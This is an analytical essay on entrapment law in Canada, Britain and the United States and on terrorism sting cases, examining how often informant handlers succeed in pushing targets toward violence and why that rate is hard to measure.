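In Canada's leading case, *R. v. Mack* (1988), police had an acquaintance of Mack's spend six months trying to persuade him to acquire cocaine for a syndicate. Mack refused until the acquaintance and his associates became threatening. The Supreme Court of Canada stopped the prosecution.

Canadian police commit entrapment if they offer someone the chance to commit a crime when they have neither reasonable suspicion of him nor a genuine inquiry under way. Even with good grounds for the offer, they commit entrapment if they go too far and induce the crime. To decide whether they went too far, a judge may consider whether an average person in the accused's position would have given in, and whether the police exploited a weakness such as an addiction. The judges in *Regina v Mack* held that the accused's predisposition is never relevant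 to that decision.

Canada also puts the burden of proof on the accused rather than the prosecution. The accused raises entrapment only after a guilty verdict and, as Holzman explains, must prove it to a judge on the balance of probabilities. The Supreme Court of Canada reserved the remedy for the "clearest of cases". If the evidence were evenly balanced, an American jury that accepted there had been inducement should therefore acquit, while a Canadian judge should let the conviction stand. Even so, Cromitie lost under the American rule, which is easier on the accused, and Nuttall won under the Canadian one.

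Because the Canadian test concerns police conduct, it can miss a weakness that the police did not know about. Muhammad Jaffer, one of 104 people arrested in an online sting against buyers of sex from minors, argued that his undiagnosed Asperger's syndrome had made him easier to induce. In *R. v. Jaffer* (2022), the Supreme Court of Canada repeated that the inquiry is about what police did, not its effect on the accused's state of mind. The judges left any change to the test for another case because the jury had rejected Jaffer's story that he went to the hotel only to gather information. The handler effect does not depend on whether the handler knew of the weakness.

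The governing decision in Britain is *R v Looseley* (2001), from the House of Lords, then the country's highest court. Under that decision, according to *Private informant entrapment as a form of Abuse of Process*, a guide by the barristers' chambers 25 Bedford Row, an officer may behave as an ordinary member of the public would and give someone an unexceptional opportunity to offend, but may not incite or pressure a person into a crime "which he would not otherwise have committed". A judge also weighs the defendant's vulnerability and criminal record. As with other claims of abuse of process, the defendant has to persuade the judge. 6KBW, another barristers' chambers, reports that the Court of Appeal restated this approach in 2018 in the case of Haroon Syed, who was serving a life sentence for preparing terrorist acts.

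Those words about a crime he would not otherwise have committed make the defendant's own readiness relevant again, though the test was supposed to be about the police. A judge can hardly say what a defendant would otherwise have done without asking what he was like. Chiao makes a similar point about the whole field, which is the best reason to read all these rulings together.

Entrapment cases provide little evidence about handlers who wanted real deaths. The Lords were concerned with agents of the state, and a defendant urged on by a private recruiter generally has no entrapment defence, so judges seldom have to work out what the defendant would have done without the recruiter.

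### Whether the target could have done it

In the Seventh Circuit case *U.S. v. Hollingsworth* (1994), Judge Richard Posner tried to bring the American test closer to the causal question. The defendants were would-be international bankers whom a jury had convicted of money laundering. An undercover agent was the only customer their company had ever had and the only person to answer their advertisement for a banking licence. Preis, in *Witch Doctors and Battleship Stalkers*, quotes the court as calling them "objectively harmless", since they had no criminal contacts, no financial skill and no access to foreign banks.

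Posner, writing for a six-to-five majority, held that the defendant must have been in a position to commit the crime as well as willing to. His training, job or acquaintances must have made it likely that, if the government had not induced him, "some criminal would have done so". A public official can take a bribe and a gun dealer can make an illegal sale, so a sting aimed at either of them takes the place of an offer that might well have come anyway. McAdams recounts in *Reforming Entrapment Doctrine in United States v Hollingsworth* that Posner believed the Supreme Court had made this change in *Jacobson* without announcing it.

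The Newburgh defendants asked for the same rule, since none of them could have got hold of a bomb or an anti-aircraft missile, but the Second Circuit refused. Newman wrote that someone who readily joins a plot to shoot down planes should not go free just because he had no missiles, and that the government need not leave him at large until a real terrorist supplies some. He also pointed to Abscam, an FBI bribery sting in which a senator and several congressmen promptly took bribes. Their office gave them something to sell, but holding office didn't show whether they had ever thought of selling it before.

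Other appeals courts have rejected the test, though it is unclear how many. Preis lists the Fifth Circuit as the third to do so, but in one case the full Fifth Circuit said only that it could not address the question because the defendant had not raised it in time.

Newman's argument about missiles concerns whom the state may punish and when it should step in, and it does little to show that Posner was wrong about the odds. An attack requires both the will and the means, so a test that ignores the means will overstate how many targets would have gone ahead. A different weakness of Posner's test is that its result depends on how one describes the crime. Cromitie had almost no chance of firing a missile, but his chance of getting a gun and shooting at a synagogue was surely higher, given that his friend David Williams bought a pistol within weeks of joining. The result also depends on how many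 real recruiters are looking for people and how easily they can reach them, and a man whom none could have found in 1994 may be easy to find online.

### Cromitie: how much of a plan is a plan

All three appeal judges agreed that Hussain had induced Cromitie, that Cromitie had no record of similar crimes, and that he had not consented readily. Predisposition could therefore rest only on an "already formed design", and Newman could find no earlier case in his court where it had rested on a design alone.

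A design can be anything from a vague idea to a precise scheme. For terrorism, the Second Circuit majority accepted a "rather generalized idea or intent" to harm American interests, because terrorism takes many forms. The judges reasoned that someone al-Qaeda might recruit has probably not chosen a target, but wants to hurt the United States, is willing to die, and will listen to a recruiter explain a plan over a week or several months. By that standard, Cromitie's remarks on the first day about martyrdom and doing something to America could amount to a design.

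The majority used his later taped statements to establish what he had meant. On one tape he reminded Hussain that he, not Hussain, had raised the subject in the car park where they met. On another he imagined telling Allah on the day of judgment that Hussain had not enticed him.

Jacobs (2013), in *United States of America v. Cromitie (Williams)*, disagreed with the majority only on Cromitie's claim. He argued that a generalized idea is close to the opposite of a formed design, and that entrapment takes such an idea and sets it in motion. He thought Hand's three kinds of proof were interchangeable only if they predicted behaviour about equally well. Someone who has committed the crime before, or who agrees at once, has shown that nothing in him stood in the way. A design is equally good evidence only if the person had developed it so far that no agent could have planted it. Cromitie had boasted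 that he had wanted to attack America since he was seven, and Jacobs noted that at that age he himself had wanted to be a fireman. Of Cromitie and the plot, Jacobs wrote, "He liked it, but he didn't form it."

On the evidence, Jacobs has the stronger case. The only evidence from before the inducement is a few untaped sentences that rest on Hussain's word. People who want to impress a friend easily say things that seem to reveal a predisposition, and Cromitie lied to Hussain about much of his past. This weakens the majority's view that inducement would rarely make someone say such things.

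The majority's account of how terrorists recruit is more persuasive, but the handler effect depends on whether Cromitie would have acted without a handler, which that account doesn't address. The trial judge had said that Cromitie was incapable of committing an act of terrorism on his own. Newman did not dispute this, but replied that Cromitie could still have been ready to take part if a real recruiter approached him. So even the judges who upheld the conviction did not hold that Cromitie would have attacked anyone if left alone.

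The government did not claim that the three recruits had committed similar crimes or had already planned one. To show that they were predisposed, it relied entirely on how fast they agreed, and all three judges, including Jacobs, thought that was enough. Yet nothing suggests that any of the recruits would have tried to attack a synagogue if Cromitie had not asked. Their predisposition was easier to establish in law than Cromitie's, even though they may have been less likely than he was to act unprompted.

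The defendants also argued that the FBI's conduct was so outrageous that it violated their right to due process. American courts recognise such a claim, but it seldom succeeds, because the conduct must "shock the conscience", which generally takes coercion or physical abuse. False friendship, cash and coaching don't qualify. Under an earlier ruling that Newman quoted, it also doesn't matter how far the government was responsible for the crime. He noted that the defendants had offered no evidence that the $250,000 exceeded what such an attack might plausibly cost to commission.

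### Nuttall and Korody: willing but unable

Before he met a handler, Nuttall had shown more willingness than Cromitie had. He had been voicing violent jihadist views at mosques around Vancouver, and the Muslims he spoke to "consistently rebuffed" him, according to CTV News' *Appeal in terror case dismissed by B.C.'s top court* (2018). Their response is a small piece of evidence about how his search for support would have gone without the police.

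The appeal court rejected several of the trial judge's findings. It held that the police did have reasonable suspicion, and that she was wrong to find that an average person would have committed the offences. It also held that she was wrong to call the officers' dealings with the couple threatening, which undercuts her view that the deceit carried an implied threat of death. The court still upheld the stay, the order that ended the prosecution, because the police had "manufactured the crime" and were the main actors in it.

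Justice Elizabeth Bennett wrote that the couple "may be very dangerous" but posed no danger during the investigation, because they had neither the means nor the ability to carry out any plan without substantial help from the police, according to a Canadian Press report on CFJC Today. Her reasoning is close to Posner's, although her court's test is officially about police conduct. Chiao reads the judgment as describing people who were predisposed to terrorism but highly unlikely to commit it, and he notes that they would have lost if predisposition alone had decided the case. He also thinks Cromitie would very likely have won under Posner's test.

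Bennett's conclusion applies to the months that the police observed, and less clearly to later years. Nuttall might have become more competent or met someone more capable. The authorities evidently had doubts too, because the couple's lawyers were due back in court the next month over a peace bond, an order that restricts people who may pose a risk.

### The Whitmer juries

In 2020 a group of men plotted to kidnap Gretchen Whitmer, the governor of Michigan, and FBI informants and undercover agents took part as the plot developed. The first federal jury, in April 2022, acquitted two of the four defendants and could not reach a verdict on Adam Fox and Barry Croft. A second jury convicted both men that August. The two trials concerned the same events but ended differently, so at least one of them is a poor guide to what Fox and Croft would have done without the FBI.

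Courthouse News' *Sixth Circuit upholds convictions of men charged in plot to kidnap Michigan* (2025) counts fourteen people charged in state and federal courts and five convicted. Juries convicted those five and acquitted five others, and the remaining four pleaded guilty. The defendants also faced different entrapment tests. Chiao lists Michigan among the states that judge entrapment by police conduct, while the federal court applied the predisposition test to other men in the same plot.

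It is hard to tell whether the entrapment defence produced the two federal acquittals, because federal defendants can deny the crime and claim entrapment at the same time, and jurors don't explain which argument convinced them. Norris thinks it did, according to Coda (2022), writing for Norris's university, and that may be right.

On appeal, Fox and Croft argued that the trial judge's rulings had weakened their entrapment defence. The Sixth Circuit's *United States of America v. Adam Dean Fox* (2025) upheld both convictions. The judges held that any errors were harmless because recordings showed the men planning, training and bringing their own weapons "without reluctance", according to CBS News' *Court affirms convictions of 2 key people in plot to kidnap Michigan*. ArcaMax adds that Fox proposed the kidnapping and planned both reconnaissance trips to Whitmer's home. These facts are better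 evidence about Fox than either verdict, but they can't show whether he would have gone as far in a group without informants. Croft asked the Supreme Court to hear his case in July 2025, partly over the standard for deciding whether a trial error mattered, and the government responded that December.

Entrapment claims can also help defendants without winning outright, which a simple count of verdicts doesn't show. Norris (2020), in *How Entrapment Still Matters*, found that such claims had contributed to full or partial acquittals, hung juries and unexpectedly lenient sentences in several terrorism cases since 2001. Prosecutors had even dropped charges and freed convicted defendants to avoid losing a retrial.

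### From "convicted" to "would have acted anyway"

When a jury convicts someone who claimed entrapment, it is tempting to conclude that he would have attacked without the informant. That conclusion depends on four premises:

1. The jurors considered entrapment. Sometimes they never get the chance. In a robbery case that the Seventh Circuit reheard in 2014, a defendant named Mayfield described an informant's persistent campaign and his own repeated resistance. The trial judge barred the defence, and the jury convicted him without any instruction on entrapment. The appeal court ordered a new trial.
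2. They rejected the defence because they found him predisposed. They may instead have decided that nobody induced him, which is what the government argued about Cromitie.
3. His predisposition came from him and not from the handler. The appeal judges could not agree on this about Cromitie.
4. A predisposed person would have acted without the handler. This is where the inference fails most badly. In most federal courts, predisposition requires neither the means to commit the crime nor any real recruiter nearby.

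Some convictions involve good evidence that the target needed little pushing. Chiao describes the case of Abdelhaleem, one of the Toronto 18, a group accused of plotting truck bombings. Abdelhaleem knew of another man's bomb plan, contacted an informant himself, and ordered and paid for several tonnes of a chemical. The informant did not invent the plot, so it might have gone ahead without an informant. Such cases seem to be uncommon in the United States. Norris and Grol-Prokopczyk estimate that only about 5 per cent of jihadi prosecutions involving informants probably thwarted a genuine threat. They based this figure on their own reading of the cases. They also proposed that the legal test should be how likely the defendant realistically was to offend without government prompting.

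### From "entrapped" to "anyone could be pushed"

When an entrapment claim succeeds, people can make the opposite mistake and conclude that a skilled handler could push almost anyone to violence. They reason that the police caused the crime, and that pressure strong enough to cause it would have moved an ordinary person.

An entrapment claim can succeed without a finding that the police caused the crime. A Canadian judge can stop a case because officers without reasonable suspicion offered the accused an opportunity to commit a crime, even if the accused accepted readily. An American jury must acquit if it has a reasonable doubt that the defendant was predisposed to commit the crime, and it doesn't have to find that the predisposition was absent.

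Even where the police did cause the crime, they may have succeeded only because of who the target was. In Nuttall's case, the appeal court expressly refused to say that an average person would have done the same, but still upheld the stay. The couple were isolated, poor and recovering from heroin addiction, and Nuttall already wanted a holy war. The ruling is therefore evidence of how four months of police attention affected two people in those circumstances.

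A hypothetical from McAdams, which Chiao retells, shows how the same sting can lead to both mistakes. Suppose police test 1,000 people, one of whom would have offended anyway, and the sting also catches 5 per cent of the rest. It catches about 51 people, about 50 of whom would never have offended without it. Anyone who looks only at those 50 will conclude that handlers are extremely powerful, even though the other 949 people refused.

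## How often handlers succeed, and why the rate is hard to know

In McAdams's hypothetical sting, police test 1,000 people and 949 refuse. No such figures are public for real terrorism stings. Researchers know a fair amount about the targets who went along, because prosecutors charged them, and almost nothing about the rest. Several counts of American cases since September 2001 show how often the authorities used informants and, to some extent, how hard the informants pushed, but they can't show how often pushing worked.

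### Twenty signs of entrapment

Norris and Grol-Prokopczyk, a legal scholar and a sociologist, published the most detailed of these counts in 2015. They collected 580 terrorism prosecutions and found an informant or undercover agent in 317 of them. They then checked each of the 317 for twenty indicators, meaning facts or allegations that would help a defendant argue entrapment. BuzzFeed News' *How The FBI Invents Terror Plots To Catch Wannabe Jihadis* lists the six that they treated as core:

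- The defendant had no previous involvement with terrorism.
- The government proposed the crime.
- Someone had to pressure or persuade the defendant to take part.
- The government offered cash or other incentives.
- The defendant was reluctant to get involved.
- The government directed the criminal acts, when it could have let matters take their course.

Of the 317 cases, 264 (83 per cent) had at least one of the twenty indicators. Those 264 had an average of 5.3 indicators each, including 2.5 of the six core ones. The average core indicator therefore appeared in about 42 per cent of them, and the average among the other fourteen was about 20 per cent.

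A case needs only one indicator to be among the 264. One of the core indicators is that the defendant had no previous involvement with terrorism, which is true of almost anyone arrested for a first terrorism offence and does not depend on what the handler did. The count therefore does not show that the FBI entrapped 83 per cent of these defendants.

The coding also counts unproven allegations. If a defence lawyer claimed that an informant had badgered his client, the case could score for pressure even if no court ever ruled on the claim. This probably inflates some scores, but gaps in the record also push scores down. Mother Jones found that in many stings nobody recorded key meetings between the informant and the target, and that defendants often pleaded guilty because terrorism charges are so hard to beat. When a defendant pleads guilty, his lawyer may never set out in court what the informant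 did. It is hard to say which error is larger.

Cases that involved a specific plot to attack something had significantly more indicators than the rest. One explanation is that fewer people are willing to plant a bomb than to, say, send money abroad, so handlers have to push harder. But bomb plots also take longer and produce more recordings, which gives researchers more chances to find an indicator.

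Indicators were more common in jihadi and left-wing cases than in right-wing ones. This could mean that agents pushed jihadi targets harder, or that right-wing targets more often had weapons and a plan of their own, so agents had less to add. Either way, the prosecutions are a sample of the people the FBI chose to investigate, and how it chose them is disputed. Michael German, a former FBI agent who had worked undercover among extremists, thought the bureau was fishing for suspects in Muslim communities and neglecting the far right. Michael Steinbach, then an assistant director of the FBI, denied this and told BuzzFeed News that the bureau sets its priorities through a yearly review of intelligence. At the time, the think tank New America had counted 48 killings by right-wing extremists and 26 by jihadis since the September 2001 attacks.

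Norris and Grol-Prokopczyk also estimated how many prosecutions had stopped a genuine threat. A journalist had suggested 1 per cent. The researchers' estimates were about 9 per cent for all jihadi cases and, as already mentioned, 5 per cent for those with informants, so the rate for those without informants must have been above 9 per cent. That pattern makes sense if informants mostly found people who had made little progress towards violence on their own, though it depends on what the researchers counted as genuine. The 5 per cent is a rough guess at how many defendants in the informant cases were dangerous without the handler, not at how often handlers succeed.

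### Other counts, up to 2026

The journalist Trevor Aaronson finished an earlier count in 2011, for the Mother Jones investigation. He and his research assistant, Lauren Ellis, reviewed court records for 508 defendants whom the government considered terrorists. Informants had targeted 243 of them, and 158 had been caught in stings. Of those 158, 49 took part in plots led by what Aaronson called an agent provocateur. According to Berkowitz, in *The Terror Factory 10th Anniversary Edition*, the term covered informants so active that one could "reasonably" call them that. The figure of 49 therefore depends on judgment, and someone else reading the same files might have counted more or fewer.

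The 49 make up 31 per cent of the sting defendants, so the FBI's operative led the plot in about a third of successful stings. This figure describes only the mix of cases, though people sometimes quote figures like it as measures of how well provocation works. It would still be 31 per cent if provocateurs had tried and failed with ten thousand other people.

Aziz, in *Race, Entrapment, and Manufacturing “Homegrown Terrorism”*, found stings in at least 290 of her 646 federal cases against Muslims between 2001 and 2021. Defendants raised an entrapment defense in only 36 cases, and the defense never succeeded. She argues that the FBI manufactures terrorists by preying on vulnerable young men, and many of the people in her case studies seem to fit that description. But she sets aside the question of whether these men would have committed terrorism-related crimes if the government had left them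 alone or merely watched them.

Journalists have continued to count sting cases since 2011. The Intercept's *FBI Stings Zero In on ISIS Sympathizers* (2017) found that the FBI had arrested 63 people in stings aimed at supporters of Islamic State, the first of whom was charged three years earlier. When *Trial and Terror*, The Intercept's database of terrorism prosecutions since 2001, listed 805 defendants, 297 of them, more than a third, had been caught in stings.

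| Count | What it covers | Total | With an informant or undercover agent | In a sting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aaronson, for Mother Jones | Defendants to 2011 | 508 | 243, informants only (48%) | 158 (31%) |
| Norris and Grol-Prokopczyk | Prosecutions after September 2001, published 2015 | 580 | 317 (55%) | Not counted separately |
| The Intercept | Defendants since September 2001 | 805 | Not counted separately | 297 (37%) |
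| Aziz | Federal cases against Muslims, 2001–2021 | 646 | Not counted separately | At least 290 (45%) |

Many of the same people appear in all four counts, so the counts can't be added together. The shares differ partly because Aziz counted only cases against Muslims, and partly because an informant can report on a suspect without running a sting.

More recent figures cover domestic-terrorism prosecutions as a whole and do not single out stings. They come from the Transactional Records Access Clearinghouse (TRAC), which obtains Justice Department data through freedom-of-information requests. TRAC's *Terrorism-Domestic Prosecutions for October 2024* reports 31 new prosecutions that month and 77 the month before. Its *Terrorism-Domestic Prosecutions for January 2026* reports 11. Swings this large probably owe more to what prosecutors decide to pursue than to how many Americans want to attack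 someone. Peter Ahearn, a retired FBI agent who defends stings, made a similar point to Mother Jones about their growth after 2001: "If you concentrate more people on a problem, you'll find more problems."

All these counts also treat very different acts as the same kind of success. Cromitie and Tarik Shah, a jazz bassist and karate master from New York, both had all six core indicators, and each adds one to the totals. Cromitie put what he thought were bombs outside two synagogues. Shah pleaded guilty in 2007 to a conspiracy in which, prosecutors said, he had sworn loyalty to al-Qaeda and agreed to teach martial arts to terrorists for $1,000 a week. He never taught a class and, as far as the record shows, did nothing beyond talking.

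### The government's reply

The FBI rejected the findings of Norris and Grol-Prokopczyk. "We don't put into somebody's head the intent," Steinbach told BuzzFeed News, and he pointed out that no court had ever found entrapment by the bureau in such a case. Aziz's figures also show no such finding, but the rulings don't settle what the defendants would have done alone.

A better reply is that a sting catches someone who would otherwise have found a real accomplice. Ali Soufan, the FBI agent who played the al-Qaeda recruiter in Shah's case, said there was intelligence that Shah and a friend, the doctor Rafiq Sabir, were already trying to reach al-Qaeda. If so, the handler effect was smaller than the case's six core indicators suggest. This evidence is relevant because it concerns what the targets did before they met a handler, but it is hard to assess from outside because Shah pleaded guilty,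 so nobody tested it at a trial of his own. The informant also spent more than two years on him, which seems a long time for a man eager to join, although some of that time may have been spent gathering evidence.

Norris answers that nobody has found active terrorist recruiters inside the United States, which weakens the reply but doesn't refute it. Aaronson found that all but three of the decade's high-profile plots were FBI stings. The exceptions were Najibullah Zazi, who came close to bombing the New York subway; Faisal Shahzad, whose bomb in Times Square failed; and Hesham Mohamed Hadayet, who opened fire at Los Angeles airport. Three is a small number compared with 158 sting defendants, but supporters of stings would say that's because the stings worked, and these counts are not enough to prove them wrong.

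Ahearn also defended stings by saying that a properly run one gives the target several chances to back out, and that if someone proposes bombing a place, "Real people call the cops." In Hay's terms, Ahearn is claiming that the offer has high diagnosticity, and he may well be right. But checking this would require knowing how many people received such an offer and backed out or called the police, and the FBI has not published that number.

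Mother Jones reports that many current and former agents acknowledge they can't say how many targets would have turned to violence without an informant.

### The missing denominator

The success rate of handlers is a fraction:

Success rate = targets who acted ÷ people whom handlers approached

The denominator of the success rate includes everyone who refused, lost interest or drifted away, but every dataset described above lists only cases that belong in the numerator. Even a perfectly measured success rate would give only the first of the two quantities needed to calculate the handler effect.

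To calculate a success rate, we would need to know how many people handlers tried to persuade, but refusals often leave no public record. Prosecutors don't charge people for turning down a crime, so a refusal produces no indictment or trial transcript. The person who refused may never learn that he was talking to an informant, and may just remember a man at the mosque with alarming opinions whom he started avoiding. If he does report the man, the authorities he contacts may be the ones running the informant, and his report may never become public.

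The FBI had 15,000 informants on its roster in 2011, and a former senior official told Mother Jones that there could be up to three unofficial ones for each of them. Many worked on drugs or organised crime, and many only listened. Still, that many informants had contact with far more people than the 243 defendants whom Aaronson traced to an informant over nearly ten years.

The success rate also depends on what counts as an approach, which is unclear. Suppose an informant chats with 200 people at a community centre and makes friends with 20 of them. He hints at violence to five, makes an outright offer to two, and one accepts. His success rate is 0.5 per cent of the people he met, 5 per cent of his friends, 20 per cent of those who heard a hint and 50 per cent of those who got an offer. The last figure is the most useful to a police chief who wants to know whether explicit offers work, but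 the first is more relevant to someone worried about a persuasive stranger who talks to everybody.

### Refusals that did get recorded

A few refusals are on record, mostly because the people who refused later agreed. The first informant the FBI sent to Shah "made little progress," according to BuzzFeed News. A second informant then asked Shah for bass lessons and became his friend. By the time of the arrest, this informant was moving into the building where Shah lived.

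Something similar happened in Florida in one of the earliest terrorism stings. Howard Gilbert, a bodyguard who gave the FBI information, posed as a convert at a mosque near Miami and made a speech about the Palestinians. Imran Mandhai, who was 19, approached him and asked for weapons and training. But Mandhai grew suspicious of Gilbert, whose attempt failed. The FBI then brought in a more experienced informant, who claimed to work for Osama bin Laden. Mandhai pleaded guilty and was sentenced to nearly 14 years. A database lists Shah and Mandhai as two successes out of two targets. If each handler's attempt is counted separately, the record is closer to two successes out of four, and the failed attempts are known only because other handlers tried after them.

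The same goes for Mack and Cromitie, whose refusals are in the law reports only because both men later gave in. If Cromitie had never called back, the FBI's case would have stalled and the public would probably never have heard of him.

People who refused and never gave in are harder to find. The worshippers in Vancouver who rebuffed Nuttall's talk of jihad are one example, though Nuttall, who was looking for support, was a handler's future target and not a handler himself. We know about them only because Nuttall ended up in court.

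Some operations had no particular target, which makes the denominator even harder to estimate. Informants have testified that the FBI sent them into mosques without a suspect in mind. One of them, Craig Monteilh, posed as a French-Syrian Muslim at mosques in southern California. He said he was told to act as a decoy for any radicals who might try to convert him, and to collect personal secrets that could help turn worshippers into informants. Monteilh is a convicted fraudster who fell out with the FBI, so his account may be unreliable, and the bureau denies that it blackmails anyone. But if his account of the decoy role is right, the denominator should include everyone who talked to him and showed no interest in violence. There is no public count of those people.

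### What official figures show

The closest official figure to a denominator for this rate is the number of FBI assessments, which are inquiries that agents can open without any allegation. During an assessment, agents may search records, watch someone in public and use informants. They can't use undercover operations until the assessment becomes an investigation, which requires some sign of a crime or a threat.

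*FBI Investigative Activities* (2026), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, counted about 127,000 assessments that the FBI opened and closed between 2018 and 2024. About 124,000 of them followed up a specific tip or activity. The FBI turned 14 per cent of these into investigations and closed the other 107,000 or so without one, 63 per cent of them within 60 days. Nextgov/FCW, which obtained a copy of the report, noted in *FBI gathered intelligence on reporters, religious orgs using ‘assessment’ authority* (2026) that the GAO had marked it for official use only.

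The proportion seems to have been smaller in the years when terrorism stings were multiplying. emptywheel's *In Last Two Years, FBI Developed Intrusive Files on 77,100 Innocent Americans*, drawing on a New York Times report, gives 82,325 assessments over two years from March 2009, of which 3,315, or 4 per cent, led to preliminary investigations. The ACLU report *Unleashed and Unaccountable* gives much the same numbers. The two periods aren't strictly comparable, because the later figure covers full investigations as well as preliminary ones.

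These figures don't give a refusal rate, because assessments cover every kind of federal crime and in many of them nobody speaks to the subject. An assessment that closes within 60 days also leaves little time for the kind of friendship Hussain built over eleven months. Cato Institute's *FBI Assessments First Amendment Surveillance Nightmare*, which made the GAO report public, criticizes the report for not showing how many assessments ended in a conviction or a plea.

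The figures do show how heavily the FBI filters people before it commits to a case. In 2016, The New York Times' *The Challenge for the F.B.I.* reported that the bureau had up to 10,000 terrorism investigations open at any time. Prosecutors had charged 58 people the year before over alleged links to Islamic State, by The Intercept's count. Agents had closed nearly all the other investigations or still had them open.

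The result can change enormously depending on the denominator. Mother Jones counted 44 new sting prosecutions between January 2009 and its 2011 investigation, roughly the period of the older assessment figures. Those 44 come to 1.3 per cent of the preliminary investigations and 0.05 per cent of the assessments. Neither percentage measures persuasion, but the second could be used to make handlers look powerless, and the count of 44 to make them look powerful.

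The FBI could probably estimate the rate better from its own files. According to GAO, staff must log the methods they use in each assessment, so the bureau should be able to count the assessments that involved an informant. It could perhaps also sample those assessments to see how often the informant raised the subject of violence and how the person being assessed answered.

### An illustrative calculation

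Aaronson's 49 defendants show how little one can say without that count. The numbers of approaches below are invented, purely for illustration.

If provocateurs approached 500 people to get those 49, they succeeded with about 10 per cent. If they approached 5,000, the rate was about 1 per cent, and if they were extremely selective and approached only 70, it was 70 per cent. The convictions on the public record are compatible with all three rates, even though a handler who wins over seven people in ten is a different kind of danger from one who wins over one in a hundred.

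Even the figure of 49 is less reliable than it looks, because people in a group plot do not decide independently. The four Newburgh men count as four defendants, but Hussain spent most of his effort on one of them, who then brought in the first of his friends. Counting plots instead of people lowers the number of successes and every rate given above.

### Choosing people who already talk about violence

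Even if the FBI published how many people its handlers approached, the success rate would overstate the share of the public they could push into a bomb plot, because handlers do not approach people at random. Agents usually check someone out before anyone befriends him, and they drop many of those who seem harmless along the way. Those who remain are much more likely than average to say yes.

Another invented example shows the size of the bias. Suppose 1 per cent of a population talks approvingly about violence. A handler would succeed with 10 per cent of these talkers and with 0.1 per cent of everyone else. The rate for the whole population is then:

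(0.01 × 10%) + (0.99 × 0.1%) = 0.1% + 0.099% ≈ 0.2%

If a handler succeeds with 50 of 500 talkers but would succeed with only one of 500 people chosen at random, applying the first rate to the general public would overstate his power about fifty times. The actual bias depends on how rare talkers are and how much more easily they give in than other people, and researchers can't learn either from stings.

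FBI assessments need extra approval when they concern journalists, politicians, religious organisations or other sensitive subjects. The Cato Institute quotes the GAO's finding that the FBI turned 48 per cent of these assessments into investigations, compared with 14 per cent of tip-based assessments overall. Cato finds this alarming, and it may be right. But the extra approval may also have filtered out weak cases at the start, which would raise the rate among the rest.

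People also talk about violence for reasons other than readiness to attack. Some are boasting, and some are lonely and say shocking things to get company. Aziz groups most of her case studies under headings such as "incompetent bombasts" and "psychologically unstable". Such people may be easier than most to lead into anything, violent or not. A high success rate with them would reflect how pliable they were as well as how much they wanted to hurt someone.

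In one respect, stings may understate what a handler could do. Targets often suspect a trap. Mandhai did, and Carrick asked in his first chat whether he was talking to a spy. Police handlers also work under rules, and if Ahearn is right, good ones keep offering a way out. A handler whom nobody suspected and who never offered a way out might persuade more of the same 500 talkers. But a companion app, unlike the FBI, doesn't start with those 500. Most of its users came for company or entertainment, so even an accurate success rate from stings would be much too high for them.

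## The gap between agreeing with violence and committing it

Far more people approve of political violence than take part in it. A handler may convince someone that an attack would be justified, but most people who believe this never carry one out. To judge how much persuasion helps a handler, we need to know how often approval leads to action and what else is required.

### How many of those who approve go on to act

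*Understanding Political Radicalization* (McCauley and Moskalenko, 2017) estimates how many people belong in its two pyramids, one of opinion and one of action. In polls of Muslims in the United States and Britain, over half saw the war on terrorism as a war on Islam, which the model counts as sympathy with the jihadist cause. At least 5 per cent, or about 50,000 adults in each country, thought that suicide bombing of civilians in defence of Islam was often or sometimes justified. The paper estimates that perhaps hundreds of jihadists act, and concludes that 99 per cent of people with radical ideas never act on them.

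This is a rough figure. Someone who told a pollster that suicide bombing is sometimes justified may have been thinking of a foreign war rather than his own city. A poll also measures opinion at one moment, while the count of people who act builds up over years and includes some who never held the opinion and so don't belong in the calculation. *Cognitive and behavioral radicalization* (Wolfowicz, Litmanovitz and colleagues, 2021) also says that under 1 per cent of people with radical beliefs turn to violence, but it cites McCauley and Moskalenko in support, so this isn't a second measurement. Still, even if ten times as many people acted as estimated, nine in ten of those who approve would do nothing.

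If a persuader brought 1,000 people to approve of attacks on civilians, and they acted as often as people who already approve, about ten would commit violence. That would be a disaster, but the other 990 would approve of violence without committing it. Ten may also be an overestimate, because people who were talked into an opinion may hold it less firmly than people who reached it on their own.

There is a similar gap between other violent thoughts and action. In studies that McCauley and Moskalenko cite, about 45 per cent of college students reported suicidal thoughts, but 5 per cent had attempted suicide. As many as 91 per cent reported homicidal thoughts, though hardly any of them will kill anyone.

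Asking people what they intend to do gets researchers somewhat closer to behaviour, although answering a questionnaire requires none of the practical steps of violence, such as finding a weapon. Moskalenko and McCauley (2009), in *Measuring Political Mobilization*, built separate scales for readiness to take legal, non-violent political action and readiness to take illegal or violent action. The two scales related differently to what people had done in the past, which supports treating activism and radicalism as separate. But across 18 samples in the review by Wolfowicz and colleagues, people who were readier for legal activism also tended to be readier for violence.

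McCauley and Moskalenko suspect that means and opportunity do more than motive to explain why so few people with violent opinions act on them. Their example is Humam al-Balawi, who had long held such opinions but spent months only calling for jihad on the internet. Then Jordanian intelligence, which meant to use him, sent him to Pakistan. This gave him the access he had lacked, and he blew himself up at a CIA base in Khost, Afghanistan.

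Few researchers have compared terrorists with non-violent people who share their cause. McCauley and Moskalenko describe a 2010 study by Bartlett, Birdwell and King of 58 terrorists inspired by al-Qaeda and 28 Muslim radicals who had not turned to violence. Both groups distrusted the government and hated Western foreign policy. The non-violent radicals were more likely to have had a job, studied at university and joined political protests. Those who became violent had often spent time with people who pressured one another and gave status to whoever was willing to fight.

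### What goes with radical attitudes, and what goes with violence

Wolfowicz and colleagues pooled 127 studies, containing 206 samples and 1,302 effect sizes, from a search that ended in March 2020. They sorted the results by whether a study measured radical attitudes, radical intentions or radical behaviour, and ranked the risk factors for each. The effect sizes are correlations, which run from 0 for no relationship to 1 for a perfect one. (A negative correlation means that a factor goes with less radicalisation.)

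| Factor | Attitudes | Intentions | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radical attitudes | – | 0.48 | 0.30 |
| Deviant or radical peers | 0.17 | No estimate | 0.30 |
| Contact with extremists online | No estimate | No estimate | 0.31 |
| Radical family members | No estimate | No estimate | 0.18 |
| Passive exposure to radical media | 0.26 | No estimate | No estimate |
| Quest for personal significance | 0.14 | 0.11 | No estimate |
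| Thrill-seeking | 0.31 | No estimate | 0.19 |
| Recent job loss | No estimate | No estimate | 0.37 |
| Criminal history | 0.29 | No estimate | 0.35 |
| Previous imprisonment | No estimate | No estimate | 0.63 |

The first row shows the gap again. Radical attitudes go along with radical intentions fairly closely and with radical behaviour less so.

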